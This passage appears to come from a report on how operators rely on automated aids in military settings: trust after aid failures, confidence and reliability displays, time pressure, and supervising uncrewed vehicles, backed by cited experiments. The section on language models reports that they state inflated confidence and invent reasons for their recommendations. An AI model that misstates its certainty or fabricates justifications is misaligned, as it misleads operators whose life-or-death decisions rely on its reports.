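
First failures are also hard to study. Each person can experience only one, because anyone who has seen the aid fail will expect it to fail again, so a sample of 40 people gives only 40 observations. An experiment that seeds many errors collects more data per person, but it measures how people treat an aid they already know is fallible. The students in the cockpit experiment encountered twelve failures and had heard beforehand that the aid might be wrong. A unit that has used accurate software for a year may be more like the participants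 in a first-failure experiment.

### When people see the aid make mistakes

Seeing an aid make errors can also lead people to trust automation too little. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army post. They judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with the help of an automated aid. The students first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after they saw it make errors, they distrusted even the reliable aids.

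*The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (2002), by Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, reports a related set of three experiments with nearly 275 students that compared advice from a machine with advice from another person. Participants favoured the machine in questionnaires, but in practice they were more likely to neglect its advice than a person's, and they tended to rely on themselves over either. The researchers suggested that people expect automation to be nearly perfect, so each error stands out and counts more heavily against it than a mistake by a human adviser, since they expect people to make mistakes.

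Participants used the aid again after the researchers explained why it might err. The researchers told them that the aid looked for humanlike shapes and could therefore mistake something like the shading of a tree for a soldier. Participants then no longer took an error as a sign that the whole system was broken, and their trust and reliance rose, even when the aid did not warrant it. They had learned that errors were normal but not how to tell which answers were wrong, so they became more willing to use any aid, good or bad.

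Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2007), again using a soldier-detection task, later distinguished two reasons why people choose poorly between an aid and their own judgement. People may misjudge which is more accurate, or they may know that the aid is more accurate and still prefer to do the job alone. Feedback on the person's and the aid's results addresses the first problem but does little for the second, so for that the researchers used training scenarios meant to change people's willingness to hand over the task.

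These results are compatible with the research on complacency because the participants had different information. The students looking for soldiers saw the aid's mistakes and could compare them with their own answers. Operators who have stopped checking an aid see few of its mistakes, so they keep trusting it. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) found that an aid lost more trust when it failed on targets people found easy than when it failed on hard ones. An air-defence crew might therefore reject a good identification system after one absurd label, and keep accepting a worse system whose mistakes all look plausible.

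### Show information, do not recommend?

Designers often take a practical rule from this research, which is to show operators the situation and leave the choice to them. Whether the rule is right depends on how often the aid errs and how much time the operator has. Suppose operators respond correctly at these rates:

| | Aid is right | Aid is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Status aid | 90% | 60% |
| Recommendation aid | 95% | 30% |

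Compared with the status display, the recommendation raises operators' accuracy by 5 percentage points when the aid is right and lowers it by 30 when the aid is wrong. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if the aid is right more than about 86% of the time (30/35). With an 80% aid, operators get 84% of cases right with the status display and 82% with the recommendation. With a 95% aid, they get about 89% right with the status display and 92% with the recommendation.

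The evidence on track records complicates this calculation, because people check an aid less as it improves. But even if operators followed every wrong recommendation, the break-even point in this example would rise only to 92%. A very accurate recommendation aid can therefore lead to more correct decisions than a status aid, but also to nearly all the worst ones. A commander who considers one downed airliner worse than many missed drones should demand a much more reliable aid before accepting its recommendations.

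Speed can outweigh all of this. Suppose twelve tracks appear within a minute, and an operator needs eight seconds per track with the status aid but four with the recommendation. In that minute, the operator would get through seven tracks with the status aid and all twelve with the recommendation. If the aid is right 90% of the time, the accuracy figures above give about 6.1 correct decisions with the status aid and 10.6 with the recommendation. The Tomahawk designers gave up speed by dropping their ranking, which makes sense for a missile with minutes of flight left but could be fatal for a ship's crew with several missiles coming in.

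A third option is to keep the recommendation and put the raw information beside it. Wickens reports that Fitri Trapsilawati and co-authors tested this with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. An aid recommended manoeuvres to keep aircraft apart. It worked perfectly over several blocks of trials, then directed one aircraft into the path of another. The standard radar display shows aircraft from above, which makes a conflict in height hard to see. Half the participants also had a side view that showed the aircraft's heights and the recommended path.

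The side view improved routine performance a little and made the first failure much less damaging. Participants who had it also answered more questions about the airspace correctly. The experiment did not include a failing status aid, so it can't show whether a recommendation with raw information beats a status aid alone. Software can also display its confidence in each case. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, pilots who saw this information had fewer icing-related stalls than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability.

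The side view worked because controllers could see the problem at a glance and because the display did not depend on the aid's reasoning. A second display fed by the same faulty identification would only repeat the error. Even an independent reading may go unused if it is hard to see or interpret. Aboard the USS Vincennes in 1988, the ship's system recorded the approaching Iranian airliner as climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

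## Displayed confidence and reliability figures

Operators who lack a clear independent reading must decide how much to trust the aid's label. Designers often try to help by showing how trustworthy the label is, and a display can do this in three ways that people easily confuse.

| What the display conveys | Example | What the operator learns about this track |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | "Labels are right 85% of the time" | Nothing that sets it apart from other tracks |
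| Confidence in the case | "Hostile, 70%" | How likely this label is to be right, if the figure is accurate |
| Certainty of the wording | "This track is hostile" or "this track may be hostile" | Possibly nothing, since software can phrase a guess as a fact |

Suppose the software labels 1,000 tracks hostile and is right about 850 of them. The commander's threshold for firing is 90%, as in the earlier example. If the display shows only the overall 85%, every label falls below the threshold, and operators with no other evidence should never fire. Now suppose the display shows 95% for 600 of the labels and 70% for the other 400, and both figures are accurate. Operators can fire on the 600 tracks, of which 570 are hostile, and spend their time looking for more evidence on the other 400.

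The overall reliability figure indicates how much weight operators should give the aid, on average, relative to their own evidence, but it does not show which of the aid's labels are more likely to be wrong.

### Telling people how reliable the aid is

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied the effect of disclosing the overall reliability of a simulated rifle-mounted aid that identifies friendly soldiers. The real device sends out a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. If no answer comes, the aid reports "unknown", and the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friendly soldier without a working transponder. In *Combat Identification (15au)*, the closing report of the Canadian defence project that included this work, Bryant (2009) notes that soldiers seem to have difficulty relying on such a device appropriately.

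The 24 participants decided whether to shoot at simulated figures, with and without the aid. The aid's reliability varied, and the researchers told half the participants how reliable it was. The task was military, but the experiment took place in a laboratory, not with a military unit.

The researchers counted shooting an enemy as a hit and shooting a friend as a false alarm. They calculated the best possible response bias from the share of enemies and the payoff for each outcome, then compared it with each participant's actual bias. The difference showed whether the participant relied on the aid too much or too little.

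Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability themselves, but those who knew the true figure relied on the aid more appropriately. People who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and people who trusted it tended to rely on it, yet belief and reliance were not closely correlated. Bryant's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it doesn't show how much disclosing the figure helped.

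A reliability figure for "unknown" responses also depends on the proportion of enemies to friendly soldiers on the battlefield. Suppose that one friendly transponder in ten fails. With 50 enemies and 50 friendly soldiers, the aid reports "unknown" for all the enemies and 5 friends, so 91% of the "unknown" targets are enemies. With 10 enemies and 90 friends, it reports "unknown" for 10 enemies and 9 friends, and the figure drops to 53%, although the aid works as before. A soldier who learned the first figure in training would then greatly overestimate the chance that an "unknown" target is an enemy.

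In another experiment in the Canadian project, changing how participants activated the aid and how it gave its answer altered their trust but generally not their reliance. A further experiment compared ways of displaying reliability. Participants distinguished friends from enemies better when the display used a graphic that dimmed and degraded as reliability fell. They relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined reliability and identity in one element instead of showing them separately.

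Information about an aid's tendencies does not always have the same effect. In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, Hollands described another study, on automatic target detection. Participants who knew the aid's bias were more likely to identify targets in line with that bias, and detection was much better with the aid than without it, whatever its bias. In the Canadian mine-detection study, by contrast, participants who had not heard about the change in false alarms were the ones whose responses shifted with the aid.

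People may also underuse an AI with a good record. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a non-military experiment, researchers told participants that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, participants got 49.8% right, a substantial improvement on their first attempts. When they also saw explanations, they got 48.8% right, although their confidence had risen. If the AI did as well in the experiment as its record suggested, they would have done far better by following it every time. Each extra point of confidence in their first answer cut the odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. The reported test statistics imply only about 27 participants, so these figures are rough.

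### Confidence in the case at hand

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a neural-network aid for detecting and handling icing. Fifteen knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other fifteen saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, which matters because the wrong response to icing can make a stall worse. A running figure probably helps because it can change after the pilot has acted, giving the pilot a reason to reconsider. An air-defence operator might benefit in the same way from seeing confidence in a "hostile" label fall as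 the track turns away. The groups were small and the task came from civil aviation, but the participants were experienced and the simulator was realistic.

Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), gave 41 students a military task. The students saw each simulated radar image for one second, after which an aid reported 75%, 50% or 25% confidence that it contained an enemy target. At each confidence level, that percentage of images did contain a target. When image quality was good, the students reported a target in 77% of the images marked 75%, 52% of those marked 50% and 34% of those marked 25%.

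Matching the percentages is a poor way to use them, even though these answers look well calibrated. Someone who ignored the images and always answered "target" when the aid showed 75% and "no target" when it showed 25% would be right 75% of the time. The averages that Spain and Bliss report imply that the students were right on only about 70% of the images at each level, although they had both the images and an accurate confidence figure.

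High confidence also made errors on empty images more common. The students reported a target in 63% of the empty good-quality images marked 75%, compared with 36% when they had no aid. Some of this increase is reasonable, because images marked 75% usually did contain a target, but in an engagement these errors would be shots at harmless objects.

The aid's reputation changed how students responded to the same confidence figure. Spain and Bliss told some students that the aid was highly advanced and others that it was obsolete, though its confidence figures were equally accurate in both cases. When image quality was poor and the aid showed 75% confidence, students reported a target in an average of 20.3 of 24 images with the "advanced" aid and 17.8 with the "obsolete" one. With good images, the description made no significant difference.

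More recent work outside the military also finds that showing the AI's confidence in each case can help. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), participants who saw the AI's confidence levels relied on it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Detailed explanations of its reasoning did not immediately change how much people relied on it.

### When the figure is wrong

All these benefits depend on the figure being accurate. A confidence figure is calibrated if advice marked 90% is right 90% of the time, advice marked 70% is right 70% of the time, and so on.

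Suppose the software marks 100 tracks "hostile, 90%" and the operator fires on all of them. If these labels are right only 70% of the time, 30 of the aircraft are harmless instead of the expected 10. The table uses the commander's earlier values, which count each missed attacker as 1 unit of harm and each harmless aircraft shot down as 9.

| | Labels are right 90% of the time | Labels are right 70% of the time |
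|---|---|---|
| Harmless aircraft among the 100 | 10 | 30 |
| Harm from firing on all 100 | 90 | 270 |
| Harm from holding fire on all 100 | 90 | 70 |

A 90% threshold means that firing and holding fire do equal harm when the displayed figures are accurate, but with the inflated figure, firing does nearly four times as much harm as holding fire. The operator has applied the commander's rule correctly and cannot see the problem on the display.

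An inflated figure also leads operators to check the wrong tracks. If they have time to check only half, they will sensibly check those marked 60%, leave those marked 90% alone, and miss the 30 mistakes among them. Operators who knew only the software's overall record would have no reason to skip those tracks, so a miscalibrated display can be worse than none. Figures that are too low lead operators to reject good advice or waste time confirming it.

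People can learn to correct for inflated figures if they see enough results. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 online participants a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgement of which colour was more common and its confidence. Participants then said whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours were equally common, so only the confidence figure could help them.

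One group had an overconfident AI, whose answers were more likely right than wrong only when it showed more than about 75% confidence. In the first ten trials, this group accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers. In the last ten of the 50 trials, they accepted 19% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones. Another group saw a reversed signal, in which higher confidence meant a lower chance of being right. In that group, 44% of participants failed to exceed 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. This suggests that people can adjust more easily to a confidence figure that is too high than to one that falls as accuracy rises.

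A command post would rarely offer such good conditions for learning. The AI in the experiment was wrong half the time, so a participant saw about 25 errors in a few minutes. An identification aid that errs on 2% of tracks would make about one error over the same number of cases, and a crew may find out days later, or never, whether a track was hostile.

Calibration can also fail after the software has passed its tests. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a paper on military decision support, warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings unlike those in their training data. It gives the example of a model that learned to identify flooded buildings from images of Houston and might do badly in Germany. If such software computes its confidence from the same learned patterns, the displayed confidence may stay high while accuracy falls. An enemy could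 exploit this with decoys. Spain and Bliss told their student participants that the aid's confidence reflected how closely the data matched a stored template of the enemy, and a good decoy would match that template closely.

### Confidence in words

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, give advice in sentences, so an operator may judge its reliability from the wording. Some military products already use these models. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* warns that the models confidently make false claims and can invent reasons for their recommendations.

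Words like "probably" and "might" are ambiguous even when people use them carefully. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) summarises experiments in which people took the same expression to mean a higher probability for common events than for rare ones. When the events were equally common, people took it to mean a higher probability if the consequences were more severe. If operators read displays this way, a "possible missile attack" would seem more likely than a "possible supply flight" even when the software had computed the same probability for both.

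Numbers avoid some of this ambiguity, and language models can learn to give them. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) compared models trained to hedge in words with a model trained to give a number. On three sets of questions, the numerical model scored 0.78 to 0.81 for how faithfully it expressed its uncertainty, and a model that included hedges within its answers scored 0.76 to 0.78. A faithful statement matches the model's own estimated confidence, but that confidence may be too high.

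A detector calculates its score from sensor data, but a language model can write "90%" as it writes any other phrase, so the number may not measure anything. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes research suggesting that stated scores imitate the language of the training data instead of reflecting real uncertainty. It also reports that researchers found these scores overconfident and could not correct them across models and datasets with any single strategy.

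A model can also abstain. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compares abstention with hedged wording and numerical scores by giving models short stories and a question about each. Some stories contain enough evidence for a definite yes or no, and others don't. A well-behaved model should answer firmly when the evidence is sufficient, and otherwise hedge, give a low score or say that it doesn't know. The paper takes it as established that language models tend to be overconfident, making firm statements where the evidence calls for hedging or abstention.

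In the fault-diagnosis experiment by Wickens and colleagues, a wrong diagnosis reduced people's accuracy far more than a missing one. A decision aid that guesses when it should abstain is therefore more harmful than its error count suggests, because it replaces missing answers with wrong ones. A firmly worded guess also looks the same as an answer with good evidence behind it.

Little is known about how soldiers respond to confident wording. Writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, the Army research psychologist Michael Hay argued that they may accept an AI's output at face value, especially if it sounds confident. He based this prediction on civilian research and wants the Army to test it in realistic training, comparing confidence scores, ranked lists and colour codes under stress and fatigue. Colour codes need particular care because they hide differences. If red covers every confidence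 score above 60%, a track at 61% looks the same as one at 99%.

Probasco and colleagues suggest that instead of saying "there is a 90% chance of an uprising", a system could report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. This wording makes clear that the figure describes the past, and a commander can ask how many cases it is based on. If unrest followed in 9 of 10 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. With 900 of 1,000 cases, the range would be about 88% to 92%, but Probasco and colleagues point out that records of uprisings number in the hundreds at most.

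## Time pressure and workload

An operator at an air-defence console may not have time to read the height of a track, let alone ask how many cases lie behind a 90% figure. Other professions face the same problem. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, give the example of emergency-room doctors, who need help that makes their decisions both more accurate and faster. These aims conflict whenever checking the advice takes time.

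### When a check is worth its time

A check is worth making if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal the error, L is the loss avoided and c is the cost of the time. Suppose that 5% of the software's "hostile" labels are wrong, that reading the height and the timetable of civil flights exposes 60% of the wrong ones, and that shooting down a harmless aircraft counts as a loss of 100. The benefit of a check is then 0.05 × 0.60 × 100 = 3. The operator should check if the time costs 2 and should not if it costs 4.

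The expected loss from stopping to check depends on what else is happening. An eight-second check may add almost none when the sky is otherwise empty, but during a raid it might raise the chance that another missile hits the unit by 4 percentage points. If a hit also counts as a loss of 100, the check adds an expected loss of 4. An operator who reads the height in quiet periods and skips it in the raid is applying the same rule both times, so less checking under pressure can be rational. Hurrying also makes a check less useful. If a rushed look exposes only 30% of the errors, the benefit falls to 1.5, and the check is no longer worthwhile even when it adds an expected loss of only 2.

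Skipping a check is a bias when the benefit of checking exceeds the value of the time it takes. This happens when the operator underestimates how often the software errs. An operator who believes that only 0.5% of labels are wrong will put the benefit at 0.3 and skip the check even when the time is worth 1. It also happens when the operator keeps the habits of the raid after the raid is over, or cuts checks equally on all tracks. Beside a civil air route where 20% of the labels are wrong, the benefit of a check is 12, so it is worth doing even in the middle of the raid.

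An operator who underestimates the software's error rate needs to see the true rate. Skipping checks is harder to fix when it is rational. Of every 100 labels that an operator follows unchecked, five are wrong, and checks would have caught three of them. Missing those three errors does 300 units of harm, but checking all 100 labels would have done 400, so an order to check everything would increase the total harm. Reducing the harm would take quicker checks, fewer tracks per operator or better software.

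Some evidence suggests that people check automated advice more when the stakes are higher. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023), participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions with advice from a fallible aid. On high-risk missions, they verified the advice more often and rejected more of the wrong advice, but their workload was also higher.

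### Good aids, bad aids and deadlines

Time pressure also makes people's own answers worse, which is another reason to follow a good aid. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) summarises a 2009 experiment in which Rice and Keller showed this. People with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid's recommendations and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while people under time pressure tended to comply and matched or beat the aid.

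*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) varied the time available and the aid's reliability in a simulated drone task in which participants looked for targets. Participants under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. Pressure seems to have made people more willing to accept advice in general, without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

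Rice and colleagues suggested that time pressure might correct people's under-use of reliable automation. This would be risky for an air-defence crew, because an enemy's new decoys could make a reliable aid unreliable overnight, and the crew would still be in the habit of complying with it. Tunstall and Rice also found that the benefit was smaller when the targets were easy to find, presumably because people could then find them without help.

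### How pressure affects the acceptance of wrong advice

Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, tested whether a more transparent display can offset the effects of time pressure. Participants chose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission by accepting or rejecting a recommender's advice, and had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. According to Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Tatasciore and Loft's participants also caught fewer of the recommender's errors under the shorter limit.

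A more transparent display made participants' use of the advice more accurate and raised their trust, but it did not reduce the harm from the shorter time limit. One likely reason is that explanations take time to read. A confidence figure is quicker to read, but confidence information did not improve accuracy in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, which used a similar vehicle task and a recommender that was right 75% of the time. Pilots in the icing simulator, however, did benefit from a running confidence display.

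The most complete figures on both kinds of error come from a civilian task. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 online participants 78 pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Each pair disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system, and could then change their own. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time. The table's accuracy figures for first answers are calculated from the published averages.

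| Viewing time | First answer right | Final answer right | Answers changed | Right first answers lost when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | 44% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | 45% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | 31% |

Advice helped most at 2 seconds, when participants also changed their answers most often. Hua and colleagues described this as greater reliance, but noted that people who make more mistakes at first will disagree with an accurate system more often. Based on the published figures, participants appear to have switched in close to half of the disagreements at both 2 and 10 seconds. Time pressure therefore seems to have produced more disagreements without making participants much more likely to switch when they disagreed.

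The losses in the last column look worse under pressure, but the difference was not statistically significant. The system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

Under-reliance hurt performance more than over-reliance at every viewing time. The published counts imply that participants rejected about half of the right advice that contradicted them and accepted about 40% of the wrong advice. They would have got 92.3% right by always following the system. Participants switched more often when they had been less sure of their first answer. When they had called it a guess, they changed it to match the system on 30% of trials where the system was right and 33% where it was wrong. When they had been "definitely" sure, they changed it on 6.7% of trials in both cases.

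The photographs were gone by the time the advice appeared, so participants could not look at them again. The experiment shows how people weigh a hurried impression against a machine's answer, but not whether they skip checks they could have made.

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) recorded checking in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*. Their 45 novices had either 5 or 10 seconds to look for guns and knives in X-ray images by moving a small window over each image. In half the trials, they first saw the result from an aid that was right 85% of the time. Average accuracy was 90.4% with 10 seconds and 83.7% with 5. Under the shorter limit, the rate of missed weapons was about 9 percentage points higher and the false alarm rate 4 points higher.

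Time pressure did as much harm with the aid as without it, so there was no sign that participants relied on the aid more when hurried. They did, however, search less of the images that contained no weapon when they had the aid. Rieger and colleagues suggested that earlier experiments had used much tighter time limits, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. Their own participants also had little reason to depend on it, since they got 88.3% right without the aid and 86.3% with it.

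In this experiment, running out of time had the same effect as answering "no weapon". Real systems also have defaults, and some are the opposite. Patriot, for example, would engage unless its crew vetoed the engagement within ten seconds. Time pressure therefore causes omission errors when the default is inaction and commission errors when the default is action, even among operators who do not trust the machine.

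### Soldiers with four seconds to decide

Salatino and colleagues tested 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Each played a drone operator who had 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack a group of enemies, with or without an AI recommendation. Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios that clearly called for an attack, 2% of those that clearly ruled it out, and 60% of those that set a military advantage against a risk to civilians or infrastructure. The researchers reported a significant effect on the decision only for the type of scenario.

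Participants felt less responsible under time pressure. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 73.3 with 15 seconds and 70.8 with 4 seconds. The AI had a larger effect, with averages of 75.2 without it and 69.1 with it. Salatino and colleagues took the lower ratings under time pressure as support for the idea that such pressure may lead to over-reliance. However, a person can feel less responsible without following the AI more often.

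*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint on a similar task with military cadets and officers, tested for over-reliance by making some of the AI's suggestions obviously wrong. Five expert officers rated 128 candidate scenarios for the task and judged 30 to have a clear answer. Participants with the AI were more likely to follow a wrong and morally questionable recommendation, but time pressure did not increase this effect.

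This is the closest evidence to a real engagement decision, and it counts against a simple rule that hurried soldiers obey machines. But an obvious error takes little time to notice, so a check may still be likely to reveal it even at 4 seconds. A 4-second limit could matter much more if the error lay in a height reading that the operator had to find and interpret.

### When pressure makes people ignore the aid

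Pressure can also stop people from using an aid at all. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people match Tomahawk missiles to missions on a computer display. They analysed data from 16 participants, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Participants could build a plan by hand or have software produce one instantly. The software's plan always met the fixed rules on guidance and warheads but was usually not the best possible.

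In one scenario, participants had five minutes to plan. In the other, new orders after three and a half minutes reversed the mission priorities and left 90 seconds to plan again. The odds of using the software were about twice as high with the new orders (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Plan quality did not differ significantly between the scenarios, perhaps because the extra help made up for the lost time.

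Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the software when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Others refused to use it because they did not know the algorithm, or because the researchers had described its plans as less than optimal. Most of these said that learning the feature had not seemed worth the effort. The best performer under pressure accepted the software's plan as good enough and then improved it by reassigning two missiles. These comments came from a small group after an hour-long session, so they suggest an explanation but do not establish it.

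The time and effort needed to use each aid may explain the result. A label that appears beside a track takes no effort to accept, so operators under time pressure are more likely to follow it. An aid that the operator must remember, open and understand takes time and effort, which are harder to spare under pressure. Practice beforehand would reduce the effort. Because the software never broke the fixed rules, the experiment shows when people use an aid but provides little evidence about whether they would have caught a bad plan.

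### Workload, fatigue and danger

Workload, the total demand on a person's attention, can reduce checking even when no deadline limits the time for a decision. In the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people missed most failures of a consistently reliable system only when they had other tasks, and each look at the engine display then took a moment away from steering. Equally busy people caught far more failures when the system's reliability varied, which suggests that checking depends on the expected chance of an error as well as on the attention it takes from other tasks.

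Time pressure and high workload often occur together. *UAV Reliability and Time Pressure Effects on Performance and Workload* (Liu et al., 2017) describes research in which time pressure raised drone operators' workload and lowered their performance, particularly in tasks that were already stressful, such as finding targets. An experiment that only shortens the deadline therefore cannot show whether time pressure or workload lowered performance.

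Fatigue builds up over hours. A tired operator may look at the right reading and fail to take it in, so a check is less likely to reveal an error. Fatigue could also make people use an aid less. In the study of undersea threat detection, trust in the aid fell as participants tired.

Danger adds fear, and high stress can move people from deliberate to intuitive thinking, which could lead to poor decisions about when to rely on a machine, according to *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023). In danger, a delay also puts the operator's own crew at risk, while a wrong shot kills strangers. A frightened operator may therefore set the penalty for delay at 12 where the commander would set it at 4, and skip a check that the commander would want.

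| Condition | What a laboratory can do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Set a deadline in seconds | Deadlines that nobody knows in advance |
| Workload | Add other tasks | Sudden, unplanned changes and the demands of a whole crew |
| Fatigue | Run long sessions or restrict sleep | Weeks of broken sleep on operations |
| Danger | Use noise, small payments or penalties | Fear of dying or of killing the wrong people |

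Time limits are easy to reproduce in experiments, which may be why studies of them are common. Most of these studies hold the limit constant for a whole block of trials. In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, however, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) expected soldiers to control uncrewed vehicles while moving and under fire, with workload and stress that change rapidly and unpredictably.

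One proposed response to high workload is adaptive automation, which gives the operator more or less help as conditions change, for example when measurements show that the operator is overloaded. This would provide relief when the operator needs it, but it would also give the machine more of the work when checking it is hardest, so the software would need to be most reliable when workload is highest.

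## Supervising several uncrewed vehicles

It often takes several people to operate one uncrewed vehicle, and armed forces would like one person to direct several vehicles instead. Nobody can steer four aircraft at once, so software plans the routes and schedules while the human supervises. But a person can supervise only so many vehicles. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that operators in the Tomahawk study did markedly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12.

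Much of the evidence on supervising several uncrewed vehicles comes from a simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The operator directs two search drones, an uncrewed boat and an armed drone, which look for moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues (2011) explain that the operator identifies each target, approves every missile launch and decides which tasks matter most. The vehicles divide the tasks by bidding. Each bases its bid on how much a task would add to the value of its own schedule, and the highest bidder takes the task. A vehicle with spare time searches wherever it is most likely to find something, but it plans only four waypoints ahead, so it can neglect a distant corner of the map. The operator can correct this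 by adding a search task there.

When the software finds a better schedule, a button lights up. Pressing it shows three shapes, which represent the current schedule, the proposed one and the operator's working version. The more colour a shape contains, the more area the vehicles will search and the more tasks they will complete. The operator can accept the proposal, keep the current schedule, or drag a task into the plan to see whether the software can fit it in. If there isn't enough time or fuel, the task pops back out.

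### Why a plan is harder to check than a label

Unlike a radar label, which is right or wrong and can sometimes be checked with a single reading, a plan is better or worse than other plans, most of which the operator never sees. There are about a billion ways to divide ten tasks among four vehicles and put each vehicle's tasks in order. The MIT software took less than a second to produce a plan for a problem of that size.

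Checking the plan one assignment at a time is slow. If an operator needs eight seconds to check each of its ten assignments, the whole plan takes 80 seconds, and in one MIT experiment the software offered a new plan every 30 seconds. Yet if each assignment is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, about 18% of plans contain at least one bad assignment.

The software may also be solving a different problem from the operator's. It looks for the plan that scores highest on an objective function, a formula that combines quantities such as target value and distance flown, using weights the designers chose in advance. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment by Forest and co-authors in which six people planned missions for several drones. Their instructions encouraged them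 to maximise target value and minimise time. By those two measures, the best plans came from an interface that did not let people change the weights. Participants said afterwards that they had also considered other things, such as risk.

Whether those participants improved the plans or made them worse depends on whether risk should have counted. Researchers therefore cannot compute an over-reliance rate until they decide which plans are wrong. Edited plans complicate the measure further, because an operator who edits a plan has neither followed nor rejected it. Outcomes also give operators little help in judging plans, since someone who accepts a mediocre search plan sees the targets the vehicles found but learns nothing about those a better plan would have found.

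### When to ask for a new schedule

In the MIT experiment, 31 people each flew three ten-minute missions. Every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, a prompt asked them to consider a new schedule, and they could also request one at any time. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) reported in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* that frequent replanning could raise workload and lower performance. The operators who did badly tended to ignore the prompts and replan rapidly on their own timetable.

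Only nine of the 31 operators consistently looked at new schedules when the software prompted them, and they performed significantly better than the rest. These nine replanned when prompted but changed about 30% of the proposed schedules. A simple log of how promptly operators open proposals may therefore make them look obedient even when they are exercising a good deal of judgement.

To estimate what these nine contributed, Cummings, How and colleagues had one person run 27 missions as a perfectly obedient operator, who opened each proposal when prompted, accepted it unchanged and added no searches. The nine covered up to 30% more area and found up to 50% more targets than this operator. They did not improve the tracking of known targets or the number of hostile targets destroyed, because the software handled both tasks well under fixed rules. Their advantage in area covered disappeared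 when prompts came every 120 seconds, probably because the vehicles then had more spare time to search on their own.

The 50% figure overstates the benefit of human supervision, since the nine were the best performers in the sample. Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, gives a fairer estimate from a later experiment in the same simulator, which included all 48 participants. On average they covered 63.0% of the area, compared with 56.2% for an obedient operator, but in 16 of the 96 missions the operator did worse than an obedient one would have.

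### Priming operators to trust more or less

Clare's experiment mainly tested whether changing operators' trust would change their results. *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, Cummings and Repenning, 2015) reported its best-known finding. The participants were MIT students and researchers, five of whom had military experience. After training, a third of them read six favourable comments about the planner from earlier users, a third read six unfavourable comments and a third read none. Each person then flew two 20-minute missions and rated their trust every two minutes.

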